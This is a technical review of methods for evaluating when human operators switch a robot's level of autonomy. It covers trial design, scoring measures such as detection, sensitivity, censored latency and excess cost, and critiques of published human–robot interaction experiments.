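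The researchers measured performance at each moment as the speed at which the robot approached its goal along the shortest route, divided by its top speed. A robot following that route at top speed scored 1, a stationary one scored 0, and one moving away from the goal scored below 0. They sorted these readings by autonomy level, by the complexity of the surroundings, and by the time since the operator had turned to the robot or away from it. This gave two curves for each level, one showing how performance recovered when the operator returned and the other how it declined during neglect.

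In an environment with a complexity of 0.35, joystick control brought a robot to its peak performance about ten seconds sooner than the other two levels. But after 30 seconds of neglect, a scripted robot was still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots at the other levels had stopped or almost stopped making progress. In their report of the same experiment, Crandall and colleagues calculated that a joystick-controlled robot needed almost constant attention to maintain an average performance of 0.30.

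In simpler surroundings (complexity 0.20), point-to-point gave better performance than scripted control but took more of the operator's time. Crandall and Goodrich concluded that the best choice depends on the circumstances unless one level beats the others on both counts. A tester can therefore plot performance against attention demand for each level and drop any level that is worse than another on both measures from the reference levels for that part. The choice among the remaining levels then depends on the objective.

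In a later simulation, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich found that performance at each autonomy level peaked at a certain attention demand, and further interaction made it worse. A robot may therefore score poorly at a given level because its operators interfere too much, so the tester should let them learn how often to intervene before recording how much attention that level requires.

The ranking also changed outside the simulator. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues had eight students drive a real robot through a condemned building, with the game Tetris as the secondary task. Scripted control had dominated point-to-point in simulation, but point-to-point reached higher performance on the real robot, though it still declined faster under neglect. The main cause was imprecise positioning, which meant the robot could misplace the markers that the operator had put on the map. Evaluators who took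 their reference levels from a simulator with perfect positioning could have marked an operator wrong for avoiding scripted control when precision mattered.

These researchers compared "interaction schemes", each of which combines a level of autonomy with its interface. A clearer map might speed up waypoint travel without any change to the robot's software, and so change which level is best for a part of the mission. A new interface is therefore a reason to measure the levels again.

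### Predicting the effect of a change in autonomy

The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Three levels for each of three robots give 27 combinations, or ten if the robots are interchangeable, even before the tester divides the mission into parts. The tester could use a model that predicts performance from a few measurements to choose which combinations are worth running.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues tested this idea with teams of three simulated robots. Each robot used either the point-to-point level or a "region of interest" level, at which the operator marked a place and the robot planned its own way there. The researchers measured attention and performance at each level with 13 people, then predicted how quickly one person would collect nine goals with each of the four possible mixtures of levels. They measured the actual times with a second group of 24 people.

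Predictions and results agreed closely in simple worlds. In complex worlds, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. In the model, each robot had its own task, but in this trial any robot could collect any goal, so overloaded operators stationed robots in different regions and ignored those with no goal nearby. The predicted order of the teams was still almost identical to the observed order, which matters more than exact times to a tester choosing the best level. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each combination of team and world had only 9 to 15 results.

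The rescue simulation by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme tested more directly whether the effects of a change in autonomy can be predicted. Sixty-four people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building and get out. The researchers assigned 16 people to each of four versions of the system. In the basic version, the operator chose every destination. The second helped the operator with a visual search task that represented identifying objects in camera pictures. In the third, an idle vehicle proposed its own destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled it. The fourth combined both changes.

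The model used records from the basic version only. These gave the probabilities for how a vehicle behaves with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to choose another vehicle, and which one the operator chooses. To represent the extra autonomy, the researchers edited the records of neglected vehicles so that a vehicle that had sat outside the building waiting for orders now went back in after 15 seconds. They then simulated 5,000 missions and averaged the results.

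The researchers compared the trial results with 24 predictions of objects collected and vehicles lost, across three new versions and four team sizes. Twenty-two predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed averages. In one of the two misses, the model predicted that two-vehicle teams with the extra autonomy would lose fewer vehicles than in the basic version, but the observed losses were higher. In the other, four-vehicle teams with both improvements collected fewer objects than predicted. The model was too optimistic about both objects and losses for this combined version at every team size.

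This success is weaker than 22 out of 24 sounds, because the researchers had first rescaled each prediction to correct for the model's known error on the basic version. The intervals were also fairly wide, and only the combined version collected significantly more objects than the basic one, so a forecast of no change might have passed some of the checks too.

The error in vehicle losses matters most for choosing reference levels. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators may have trusted the autonomous vehicles too much, though they call this unsubstantiated. The model assumed that people would behave as before when the vehicles changed, so it could not have predicted such an effect. A tester can reasonably use such a model to discard clearly poor levels, but should try the remaining ones with people before treating any as the reference.

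### When the best level depends on the operator

Different people do best at different levels of autonomy, which averages can hide. Wright, Chen and colleagues studied this at the US Army Research Laboratory in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (2013), using RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage several robots. Thirty people each supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while watching for armed people and vehicles around them.

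Each person completed one mission at each of three levels. At the manual level, the operator planned the routes and kept the vehicles the right distance apart. At the semi-autonomous level, RoboLeader controlled the spacing. At the level called fully autonomous, it also proposed new routes when something blocked the way, but the operator still had to approve them.

| Average result | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
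|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Workload rating | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Both automated levels led to significantly better detection than manual control, and workload fell with each increase in automation. Based on these averages, a tester who cared most about detection might choose the middle level, and one who cared about workload would choose the highest.

The results differed when Wright and colleagues divided participants by score on a test of spatial orientation, which measures how well people can imagine themselves facing another way. Those in the lower half detected more targets with each increase in autonomy. Those in the upper half did best at the middle level and worse at the highest, where they performed about as well as the lower half. They still did better at the highest level than under manual control, so the evidence supports changing the kind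 of help RoboLeader gives them rather than removing it.

The finding needs some caution because, although the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.030), a second test of spatial ability, which asked people to compare drawings of rotated cubes, showed no such pattern (p = 0.881). Each half contained only 15 people, and the researchers examined several personal characteristics and several outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. The study also kept the same level of autonomy throughout each mission, so it cannot show whether the two groups would differ in every part or only when the route had to change.

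The choice of participants can hide such differences. Rebensky and colleagues excluded eight of the 49 people who completed the drone experiment, six of them because their measured trust or distrust in the drones was far from the average. Excluding outliers is common, but people with unusual trust may be the ones who work best at an unusual level of autonomy. A tester establishing reference levels should at least check whether including them changes the answer.

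### One reference level or one per group

Suppose a second group of operators takes 170 seconds to cross the rubble by joystick instead of 120, with all other times in the example unchanged. Their best sequence is autonomous search in the corridor and waypoint travel for the rest of the mission, which takes 313 seconds. If they followed the first group's reference and used the joystick in the rubble, they would need 336 seconds. Scoring them against that reference would therefore penalise them for a choice that saves 23 seconds.

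Averaging the groups hides that each has a clear best sequence, by 27 seconds for the first group and 23 for the second. If the groups are the same size, the average joystick time in the rubble is 145 seconds. The first group's best sequence then averages 311 seconds across both groups, and the second group's averages 313.

A separate reference for each group would score both correctly, but the tester would have to repeat the fixed-level runs with enough people in each group. The tester must also assign new operators to a group before scoring them, because choosing the groups after seeing the results could make almost any operator's choices look right. Separate references can also hide problems with the interface. The second group may be slow with the joystick because the camera picture is confusing, and making waypoint travel their reference level would hide a fault that the designers could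 fix.

For most tests of a vehicle, a single reference seems the better starting point, provided it comes from operators with the same skills as the eventual users. Crandall and colleagues advise choosing such operators when measuring neglect tolerance, and the same applies to the whole cost table. Reference levels from engineering students may not suit firefighters. A single reference also allows a fair comparison between two vehicles that the same people will operate.

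Separate references for different groups of operators are justified when a test taken beforehand can identify the groups, the difference between them reappears in new runs, and it is large enough to change the best level by more than the tolerance. The RoboLeader result does not yet meet these conditions, because it appeared on only one of two spatial tests in a single experiment. It is still a good reason to record operators' spatial ability during the fixed-level runs and check whether the same level is best for the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves.

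## Running the trial and scoring the choices

Once a tester has established the reference levels, operators can run the vehicle with every level available, and the tester can compare their choices with the reference levels. In this trial, only the operator can change the level, so every switch is the operator's choice.

It helps to divide the trial into short legs, each with at most one required switch, and to have the tester set the autonomy level at the start of each leg. Every operator then faces the same number of required switches. In an uninterrupted mission, one mistake changes which switches are required later. For example, a search robot mistakenly left in autonomous search throughout the rubble is already at the best level when it enters the hall, so the operator no longer needs to make the switch the tester planned there. A few uninterrupted missions at the end can show whether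 people behave differently without these resets.

### Training to a criterion

An operator who is still learning the controls will choose slowly with any vehicle. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people supervising a semi-autonomous remote robot, found that novice, intermediate and expert users differed in when they intervened and how they made that decision. Giving everyone an hour of practice would leave some people much more skilled than others, so it is better to train each person to a set standard.

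For the search robot, the standard might require operators to name an acceptable level in at least nine of ten practice situations and to engage any level within five seconds of being told which one. Someone guessing among three levels would pass the first part only about once in 2,800 attempts. Practice should take place in a different building so that operators do not learn the floor plan. They also need to know the objective used to set the reference levels. If the tester wants speed but an operator cares more about avoiding scratches, they may disagree about the best level even though the operator understands the robot perfectly.

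Training operators to a criterion makes them more alike, but it can also hide how hard a vehicle is to learn. The tester should therefore record how many sessions each person needed to reach it.

### Scripting the events

Half of the legs contain an event that changes the reference level. For example, a robot searching autonomously reaches rubble and needs joystick control, or a robot under joystick control enters the open hall and should return to autonomous search. The trial needs switches in both directions, since emergencies alone would not test the return to autonomy.

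The other legs contain a control interval, in which the robot is already at an acceptable level and no switch is needed. These intervals should resemble the events as closely as possible. If the display shows a warning at every event but never in a control interval, an operator who simply reacts to warnings will appear to judge autonomy levels very well. The tester can avoid this by including some situations that only appear to need a switch, such as a low step that the robot can climb in autonomous search. The control intervals should also start from the same mixture of levels as the events.

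The tester then decides how long after an event a switch still counts as a response to it. If this window is too short, the tester will score slow but correct responses as misses, and if it is too long, unrelated switches will count as responses. For the search robot, pilot runs might suggest 30 seconds. The tester uses the same window for the control intervals, so that an operator who switches level at random is equally likely to do so in either kind of leg. The tester has to set the window before the trial, because lengthening it afterwards could improve a disappointing result.

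Each operator should get the legs in a different random order, with the event at a different time in each leg. Otherwise, operators may learn that every second leg needs a switch, or that something always happens after a minute. Rubble is hard to move between runs, but the tester can vary the starting point and the route.

Even with a well-chosen order, places can differ in ways that affect the results. *A Methodology for Testing Unmanned Vehicle Behavior and Autonomy* (Gertman, McFarland and colleagues, in NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems Workshop*, 2007) describes an example from Idaho National Laboratory, where operators used a robot to find radioactive sources. The location of the source affected their performance, and interviews suggested that this was due to the size of the area they had to search. When the researchers divided several measures by floor area, the effect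 of location disappeared and the differences between groups and conditions became clearer. Anyone testing switching should likewise record the length and area of each leg and, where possible, use the same places for events and control intervals.

### What to record

For each required switch, the log needs to show when the event happened, when the display changed, when the operator gave the command and when the vehicle engaged the new level. In the earlier example of the collapsed stairwell, those times would be 0, 3, 15 and 16 seconds.

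The time of the event has to come from something other than the robot's sensors, such as an overhead camera or a marked line on the floor. If the clock started when the robot detected the drop, the timing would leave out any delay caused by poor sensors. All the recording devices need synchronised clocks, since a two-second error between the robot and the laptop would be twice as long as the whole engagement step. If the robot never detects the event, the tester leaves the display entry blank but still scores the leg.

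Other data besides these four times are worth logging. At Idaho, computers recorded the operator's actions, the state of the system and the experimenter's inputs. Gertman and colleagues used these logs to count how often the robot had to protect itself ("robot initiative") and how often an operator tried to force it along a path they had already learned it could not follow ("operator confusion"). These counts revealed differences in performance even though almost everyone finished the task in similar times. In a switching trial, repeated attempts to force the robot forward could show that an operator has noticed a problem but does not realise that a different level of autonomy would solve it.

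One of the Idaho measures came from reanalysing old logs. The researchers had used joystick movement to represent the operator's effort, but some operators preferred not to use the joystick, so the researchers switched to the percentage of time the operator spent using either the joystick or the mouse. Keeping the raw data made this possible, but a tester who tries many measures after a trial will probably find some that separate two vehicles by chance. Testers should fix the main scores before the trial and run a new trial to confirm any measure they find later.

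A computer can also calculate some scores while the vehicle is working. *Real-Time Assessment of Robot Performance During Remote Exploration Operations* (Schreckenghost, Fong and colleagues, 2009) describes software that monitored data streams from NASA's K10 rovers, computed performance metrics and displayed them on web pages. The researchers tested it at Moses Lake Sand Dunes in Washington in June 2008. In related work on robotic reconnaissance, Schreckenghost, Fong and colleagues computed metrics to help supervise the robot during a shift and debrief the team afterwards (*Measuring Robot Performance in Real-Time for NASA Robotic Recon Operations*, 2009).

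In *Measuring Performance in Real Time during Remote Human-Robot Operations with Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost, Milam and Fong (2010) then applied the approach to operations in which people and robots can reallocate tasks between them. They defined new metrics for the effectiveness and efficiency of these operations and used them during a simulated NASA lunar mission. Live results would also help in a switching trial, because the tester could spot a failed sensor or a gap in the log before losing a whole day's data. However, the operator should not see the switching scores, because a rising count of seconds at the wrong level would be a warning that the vehicle does not provide.

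### Scoring whether and where operators switch

Suppose ten operators each complete eight legs with the search robot, four with a required switch and four without. Of the 40 required switches, they make 30 to the right level, make 4 to a wrong level and miss 6. They also make an unneeded switch in 8 of the 40 control intervals.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Required switches followed by any change of level within the window ÷ all required switches | 34 ÷ 40 = 85% |
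| Selection | Changes to an acceptable level ÷ required switches detected | 30 ÷ 34 ≈ 88% |
| Overall accuracy | Changes to an acceptable level ÷ all required switches | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Unneeded switching | Control intervals with a change of level ÷ all control intervals | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |

Overall accuracy is detection multiplied by selection. Reporting the two separately is useful because low detection suggests that operators do not notice when the situation changes, while low selection suggests that they notice but do not know which level is best. If an operator changes level twice within the window, the first change counts for selection.

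The fewer levels a vehicle has, the easier it is to get a high selection score by chance. The search robot has three levels, so someone who knows that a switch is needed but picks the new level at random will be right half the time if only one alternative is acceptable. On a vehicle with two levels, any switch from the wrong level goes to the right one, so the selection score is always 100% and provides no information.

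Overall accuracy covers only the legs that need a switch, so an operator could improve it by switching at every opportunity. On a vehicle with two levels, an operator who changed level in every leg would have perfect accuracy but would also make an unneeded switch in every control interval.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish a signal from its background, provides a score that takes both kinds of leg into account. It is called sensitivity, or *d′*:

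*d′* = *z*(detection) − *z*(unneeded switching)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An 85% detection rate corresponds to 1.04 and a 20% rate of unneeded switching to −0.84, so:

*d′* ≈ 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88

The theory assumes that on each leg the operator forms an impression of how much a switch is needed, and changes level if that impression exceeds a personal threshold. The impressions vary from leg to leg, so a harmless step may look more worrying than real rubble. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression on legs that need a switch and the average on legs that don't. At zero, the operator cannot tell the two kinds of leg apart. At 1.88, a randomly chosen leg that needed a switch would give a stronger impression than a randomly chosen leg that didn't about 91% of the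 time.

An operator with a lower threshold will detect more required switches but make more unneeded ones. With the same sensitivity of 1.88, a cautious operator might detect 60% of required switches and make unneeded switches in 5% of control intervals, while an eager one might detect 95% and make unneeded switches in 41%. Their accuracy would differ greatly even though they were equally good at telling when a switch was needed. Sensitivity is therefore the better measure of how clearly the operator perceives the situation. The choice of level still needs its own score, because all four switches to a wrong level count as detections when sensitivity is calculated.

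Combining operators' responses before calculating sensitivity can also be misleading. If half the group were like the cautious operator and half like the eager one, their combined rates would be 77.5% and 23%, giving a sensitivity of only 1.49. Calculating sensitivity for each person avoids this problem but requires more than four legs of each kind. Someone who detects all four required switches has a rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction adds half a response to the count and one leg to the total, but with so few legs it would change the result a lot.

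The example's results are fairly uncertain even for the group. If all 80 legs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 86% for overall accuracy and from about 1.2 to 2.5 for sensitivity. Legs by the same operator tend to be similar, which usually makes the true intervals wider. Testing more operators would help more than adding many legs for the same ten.

### How often a switch is needed

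Half of the legs in this trial need a switch, which may be far more than in a real search. This affects how useful the operators' switches would be outside the trial. In the example, 34 of the 42 legs in which they changed level actually needed a switch, or 81%. If only one leg in ten needed a switch and the operators behaved in the same way, the proportion would fall to 32%:

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.32

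Operators probably would not behave the same way. If they rarely needed to switch, they might require stronger evidence before switching, so they would miss more needed switches but make fewer unneeded ones. They might also pay less attention, which would reduce sensitivity itself.

Sibley, Coyne and Sherwood (2017), in *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems*, criticise most research on supervisory control for a similar reason. Automation is generally meant to reduce how often people have to interact with a system, yet researchers usually study situations that require frequent interaction, because these provide a clear way to assess performance. Sibley and colleagues argue that this limits how far the results apply to other missions. A tester can reduce the problem by adding some long runs with only one or two events. These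 would produce too little data for precise scores, but a much lower detection rate than in the short legs would show that the short-leg results were too optimistic.

### Including missed switches in the latency

Switching latency ends when the vehicle engages an acceptable level, so only 30 of the 40 required switches in the example have a measured latency. Averaging only those 30 can make a worse system look faster because it leaves out the other 10.

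Suppose operators test two displays, each with 20 easy events and 20 hard ones. With display A, they make the right switch after 8 seconds in the easy events and 20 seconds in the hard ones, for an average of 14 seconds. With display B, they take 8 seconds in the easy events and miss all the hard ones. B's average measured latency is 8 seconds, so it appears faster only because the missed events are left out of the average.

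A missed switch is still informative, because the tester knows its latency was longer than 30 seconds. Statisticians call this a censored observation. In the example, the tester would treat the six missed switches as censored, along with the four switches to a wrong level if nobody corrected them within the window. If operators had engaged the right level in 20 of the 40 cases by 15 seconds, the median latency across all 40 would be 15 seconds, which is longer than the median of the 30 successful switches alone.

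When every leg lasts for the full window, the tester only has to plot the percentage of all required switches completed by each second. Some legs may end early, for example because the radio fails. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, can include these legs for as long as they lasted. At each moment when somebody switches, the tester calculates:

share still waiting = previous share × (1 − switches at that moment ÷ legs still under observation)

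Suppose there are five legs. Operators make the right switch after 6, 10 and 20 seconds in three of them, the radio fails after 12 seconds in another, and the operator misses the switch in the last. The share still waiting after 20 seconds is:

4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%

Leaving out the interrupted leg would give 25%, and counting it as a miss would give 40%. The method assumes that the interruption was unrelated to how soon the operator would have switched. It would be wrong for a leg that ended after 12 seconds because the robot fell down the stairs, since the late switch caused the fall. That leg should count as a missed switch for the full 30 seconds.

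Latency also depends on how much operators value speed. Someone who immediately picks the first level in the menu may respond faster than someone who thinks about it, but will more often be wrong. The tester should give everyone the same instructions about speed and accuracy, and compare the latency of two vehicles only alongside their scores for selection and unneeded switching. A fall in latency from 16 seconds to 10 is an improvement if those scores stay the same. If selection also falls from 88% to 60%, operators may be guessing sooner.

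### Time at the wrong level and excess cost

Time at the wrong level is the total number of seconds during which the level in force is outside the acceptable set. For the two displays, and counting only the 30-second window, the average is 14 seconds per event with display A and 19 with display B:

(20 × 8 + 20 × 30) ÷ 40 = 19

This ranks the displays correctly. Measured over the whole leg, it also includes the time operators lose after an unneeded switch and the time before they correct a wrong choice. However, it counts every wrong second equally, although ten seconds of waypoint travel in the rubble do much less harm than ten seconds of autonomous search.

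Excess cost allows for this difference:

excess cost = cost of the levels used − cost of the best sequence of levels

The expected times come from the earlier table of fixed-level runs, plus 8 seconds for each switch. For example, a robot that arrives at the rubble in autonomous search should need 128 seconds to cross it, including the switch to joystick control. If the operator never switches, it takes 240 seconds, which is 112 seconds longer.

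Suppose half of the required switches in the illustrative trial were from autonomous search to joystick control in the rubble, and half were from joystick control to autonomous search in the hall. Operators who chose a wrong level kept it until the end of the leg. The costs might then be:

| What the operators did | Legs | Excess cost per leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in autonomous search in the rubble | 3 | 112 s | 336 s |
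| Stayed in joystick control in the hall | 3 | 92 s | 276 s |
| Switched to waypoint travel instead of joystick control in the rubble | 4 | 30 s | 120 s |
| Left joystick control for waypoint travel in the rubble without need | 4 | 38 s | 152 s |
| Left autonomous search for waypoint travel in the hall without need | 4 | 13 s | 52 s |
| Made the right switch, but an average of 10 s late | 30 | 5 s | 150 s |
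| All legs with an excess cost | 48 | | 1,086 s |

Late switches lose only half a second for each second of delay because the robot still works at the wrong level, at half the speed of the right one. The six missed switches account for more than half of the total time lost, so a more noticeable prompt could save more time than a clearer explanation of the levels. Overall accuracy does not count unneeded switches, although they lost 204 seconds, more than the switches to a wrong level.

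Two trials can have the same accuracy but very different amounts of excess time. For example, two groups might each face 40 required switches to joystick control in the rubble and get 30 of them right without delay, for an accuracy of 75%. If one group chooses waypoint travel in the other ten cases, its excess time might total 300 seconds. If the other group stays in autonomous search, its total might be 1,120 seconds, almost four times as much.

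In that case, the detection scores would also differ, at 100% and 75%. But the consequences can vary even when detection and selection are identical, because a missed switch in the hall wastes a minute and a half, while one at the stairwell may destroy the robot.

The tester could instead subtract the best sequence's average time from the time each operator took. The result would reflect driving skill and luck as well as the choice of level. Using the average costs from the fixed-level runs isolates the choice, but could miss harm that didn't occur in those runs, such as damage from taking the joystick too late. If the two calculations give very different totals, the tester should check whether something is missing from the cost table.

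### How the scores fit a wider evaluation

Testers need to score the switches as well as count successful missions. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, the source of IDA's framework, that mission outcomes alone cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities, because a person or machine may perform poorly without the team failing. For example, a robot left in autonomous search on the stairs might get down safely nine times and fall on the tenth, so a trial with only a few missions could easily miss the danger.

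Their framework divides measures into capability (what the team can do before the test begins), interaction (how it works together) and performance (what it achieves). Interaction includes "agency shifting", or how and when roles and control change within a team and how the team adapts. They give no formula for it, but a log of the autonomy levels engaged would show when control changed, and detection, selection and latency would show how well the team managed the change.

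Interaction also includes intervention, or how much teammates affect each other's actions. Wojton and colleagues report earlier findings that some intervention improves a team's performance but too much harms it, so neither a low nor a high number of switches is a good target in itself. Scoring required and unneeded switches separately shows whether a team intervenes too little or too much.

Optimality, one of the performance measures, is how far a decision maximises utility, given the value and probability of each possible outcome. Excess cost is similar, but the tester calculates it with information that the operator may not have. Wojton and colleagues caution that people in real life often lack the information needed to find the optimal decision. An operator who cannot see that the rubble continues around a corner may make a sensible choice and still have a high excess cost. This could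 be a reason to improve the display rather than retrain the operator.

Their definition of timeliness, by contrast, is the time taken to complete a task, or the share of the assigned time that the team spends focused on it. A team could do well on this measure and still have poor switching latency. They also list robustness, which requires decisions to be safe across a wide range of scenarios as well as effective on average. This is a reason to report the search robot's highest-cost legs alongside its average excess cost.

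Speed and accuracy do not show how hard the operator had to work. Sibley and colleagues recommend also measuring the operator's state, by asking about workload, fatigue and situation awareness and by tracking the operator's eyes continuously. Operators might reach 75% accuracy with either of two displays, but if one requires them to stare at the screen throughout, they may not be able to sustain that accuracy in a longer mission.

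Workload ratings can mislead when participants judge the task against experiences outside the trial. In the Idaho study, many participants compared the task with their experience of combat, and so rated every way of controlling the robot as very easy. The ratings did not show differences that the researchers could see in other data. Participants hunched towards the monitor when they had only the video to guide them, but sat more comfortably when the robot did more of the work. They also spent much less time using the controls at the most autonomous setting. A rating scale with examples from the trial itself, such as "as demanding as steering through the practice rubble", might have avoided the problem.

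Gertman and colleagues also tried to combine their measures into one score for each group and way of controlling the robot. They averaged quantities such as time taken, operator confusion, robot initiative and workload, after dividing many of them by a maximum. The highest score was 0.838, for bomb disposal specialists using the most autonomous setting. They presented the scoring method as a first attempt. Such a score is convenient for ranking systems, but if the maximum comes from the people tested, one very slow participant can improve everyone else's result. It also gives each measure a weight that may not match its importance to the mission. Excess cost is a better summary for a switching trial because its weights come from the objective the tester chose at the start.

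Even scores that seem simple need a published definition. Teo, a researcher at the University of Central Florida, analysed 74 studies of human-autonomy teaming by ten researchers from military laboratories, partly to see which concepts were measured and defined in the most varied ways. Two trials could both produce a "switching accuracy" of 75%, even if one counted any change of level as correct and the other allowed a minute to respond. A useful test report would therefore give the formula for each score, the length of the response window, how missed and interrupted legs were treated, and the proportion of legs that needed a switch.

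## What happens when operators choose the level

Researchers who let operators change a robot's level of autonomy have mostly measured how well the mission went and how much operators used each level. They have rarely checked whether each choice was right, which would require a reference level to compare it with. Their experiments still show how people switch levels when they are free to, and how easily factors other than the robot's autonomy can change their choices.

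### Free switching compared with fixed levels

*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) reports a University of Birmingham experiment in which 24 people drove a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. Data from 23 of them were usable. The maze measured 11 by 13.5 metres and had only one route. Each person made the trip three times. On one trip they used only the joystick. On another they used autonomous navigation, clicking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. On the third they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

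The researchers made each level of autonomy harder to use in a different part of the maze. In one area, they added random noise to the robot's laser readings, which made it harder for the robot to locate itself and avoid obstacles. In another, the operator had to say whether each of ten pairs of pictures of 3D objects showed the same object or mirror images. The robot crossed both areas on the way out and on the way back. The researchers told operators to prioritize the pictures over driving, because participants in a pilot study who were asked to do both as well as they could had ignored the pictures or guessed.

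Everyone first had to complete a practice course with each kind of control, within a time limit and without a collision. The order of the three trips varied from person to person.

| Average result | Joystick only | Autonomous navigation only | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 453.9 s | 490.0 s | 419.2 s |
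| Workload rating | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Free switching was significantly faster than either fixed level, though it saved only 16 seconds, or just under 4%, over the joystick. It led to far fewer collisions than the joystick and about as many as autonomous navigation. More than half of its advantage over the joystick in the combined score therefore came from avoiding collisions. Operators did about equally well on the pictures in all three conditions. They found free switching harder than autonomous navigation, perhaps because they had to keep judging when to switch.

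The size of these differences depends on the faults the researchers chose. In his doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control*, Chiou (2017) explains that the joystick beat autonomous navigation because the noise stopped the robot, while the pictures often only slowed the operator. Milder noise might have reversed that order. The autonomous condition also included some human help, since the experimenter told operators to free a stuck robot with the joystick. The advantage of being able to switch over using only the joystick seems to extend beyond the simulator. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) included an experiment with a real robot and again found that operators who could switch outperformed those who could only steer.

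Beating both fixed levels shows that the operators chose better than someone who always picks the same level, but not how close they came to the best sequence. The 2016 experiment had nearly everything needed to measure this, because each person had driven the same maze at each fixed level. Recording when those trips entered and left the noisy area and the picture area would have shown how long each part took at each level, and so given a reference level for each part. Chiou and colleagues reported only averages for whole trips. They also recorded the time and position of every switch, but suggested using these records to train an automatic switching system rather than to score the operators.

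### How much operators differed

According to Chiou's thesis, operators in the free-switching trips spent an average of 62.7% of the time in autonomous navigation, with a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points. Most used it for more than 60% of the trip, but one smaller group split their time about equally between autonomous navigation and the joystick, and another mostly used the joystick.

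The number of switches varied even more. Operators averaged 9.78, and about three-quarters made fewer than 11, but one made 37. He briefly took the joystick at almost every corner because he felt the robot handled corners badly.

An operator who started in autonomous navigation and used the joystick only in the noisy area would have needed at most four switches, and the average operator made more than twice as many. Chiou thinks the extra switches may reflect personality, trust in the robot and general alertness. He also considers many of the switches at corners unnecessary. He may be right, but autonomous navigation might have been slower there, and without a reference level for corners nobody can tell whether the man who made 37 switches switched too often.

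The thesis reports no correlation between the number of switches and completion time (*r* = −0.43, *p* > 0.05), and concludes that people switched partly for reasons unrelated to performance. But with 23 people, a correlation of that size has a *p*-value of about 0.04, so the two figures are inconsistent. If the correlation is correct, people who switched more tended to finish sooner, which weakens the conclusion. The share of time in autonomous navigation had almost no correlation with completion time (0.012), although people who used it more rated the task as easier.

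Some operators switched before anything had gone wrong. They engaged autonomous navigation when they expected the pictures, or took the joystick where they thought the robot would get stuck. They could do this because the noise and the pictures were in the same places on every trip. If a tester started the clock when the noise began, these operators would have a negative switching latency, which would reflect their memory of the maze rather than a reaction to the robot. The thesis gives no latencies, so it's unclear how common this was.

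### A display of the robot's health

*Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a health bar like those in video games would help operators decide when to switch levels. The bar showed an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the robot's ability to work without degraded performance. It was green above 0.7, amber between 0.5 and 0.7, and red below 0.5, with gradual changes between the colours.

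Eight people drove a simulated Husky robot through rough terrain, obstacles and areas of laser noise, once with the bar and once without. They could switch between a joystick and waypoint navigation, and they also compared rotated objects throughout. The researchers told them to prioritise the robot and minimise its chance of failing. In the analysis, the researchers classed the robot as "unhealthy" whenever its health was below 0.7.

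| Average result | With bar | Without bar | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick use while the robot was unhealthy | 64.6% | 45.2% | 0.02 |
| Joystick use over the whole task | 49.1% | 39.8% | Unclear |
| Time the robot was unhealthy | 61.9% | 78.0% | 0.17 |
| Completion time | 174.4 | 175.3 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on the object task | 90.1% | 94.6% | 0.02 |

With the bar, operators used the joystick for significantly more of the time that the robot was unhealthy. Multiplying the averages suggests only a slight increase when the robot was healthy, from roughly 21% of the time without the bar to 24% with it. So the bar seems to have changed when operators took over more than it increased their general preference for the joystick.

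It is unclear whether total joystick use changed. The paper's results table gives *p* = 0.00, but the text says the difference was not significant. The *t*-score in the table can't resolve this, because it is 2.36 for every comparison, which is the threshold for significance with eight people, not the result of a test.

The bar did not significantly change completion time, the number or speed of answers on the object task, or any of the workload ratings, but accuracy on the object task fell. Ramesh and colleagues had expected the bar to reduce the effort of deciding when to switch. They explain the result by saying that it gave operators one more thing to watch.

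The robot had the same two levels and the same navigation software in both conditions, but operators used the levels differently. A tester who scored only the choice of level could therefore have given the same autonomy two different scores. That difference is useful to someone buying the complete system, because the display comes with the robot, but it confounds a comparison of two robots' autonomy.

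It is harder to say whether the bar improved the choices. Joystick use while the robot was unhealthy measures accuracy only if the joystick was the best level whenever health was below 0.7, a threshold the researchers chose by judgement from earlier studies. The comparison is also partly circular, because the bar displayed the same number that they used to score the operators. Someone who obeyed the bar would score well even where it was wrong, and three participants felt that its colours sometimes didn't match the robot's state. One found amber confusing because it didn't indicate which level to use.

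Each condition also had its own arena, so differences in terrain might explain part of the result. The paper doesn't report how often operators switched or how quickly, so operators with the bar may have kept the joystick longer without taking it any sooner.

### How soon operators respond

In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. The robot occasionally got stuck. The researchers set its autonomy level, either teleoperation or waypoint travel, and measured how long it stood still before its operator dealt with it.

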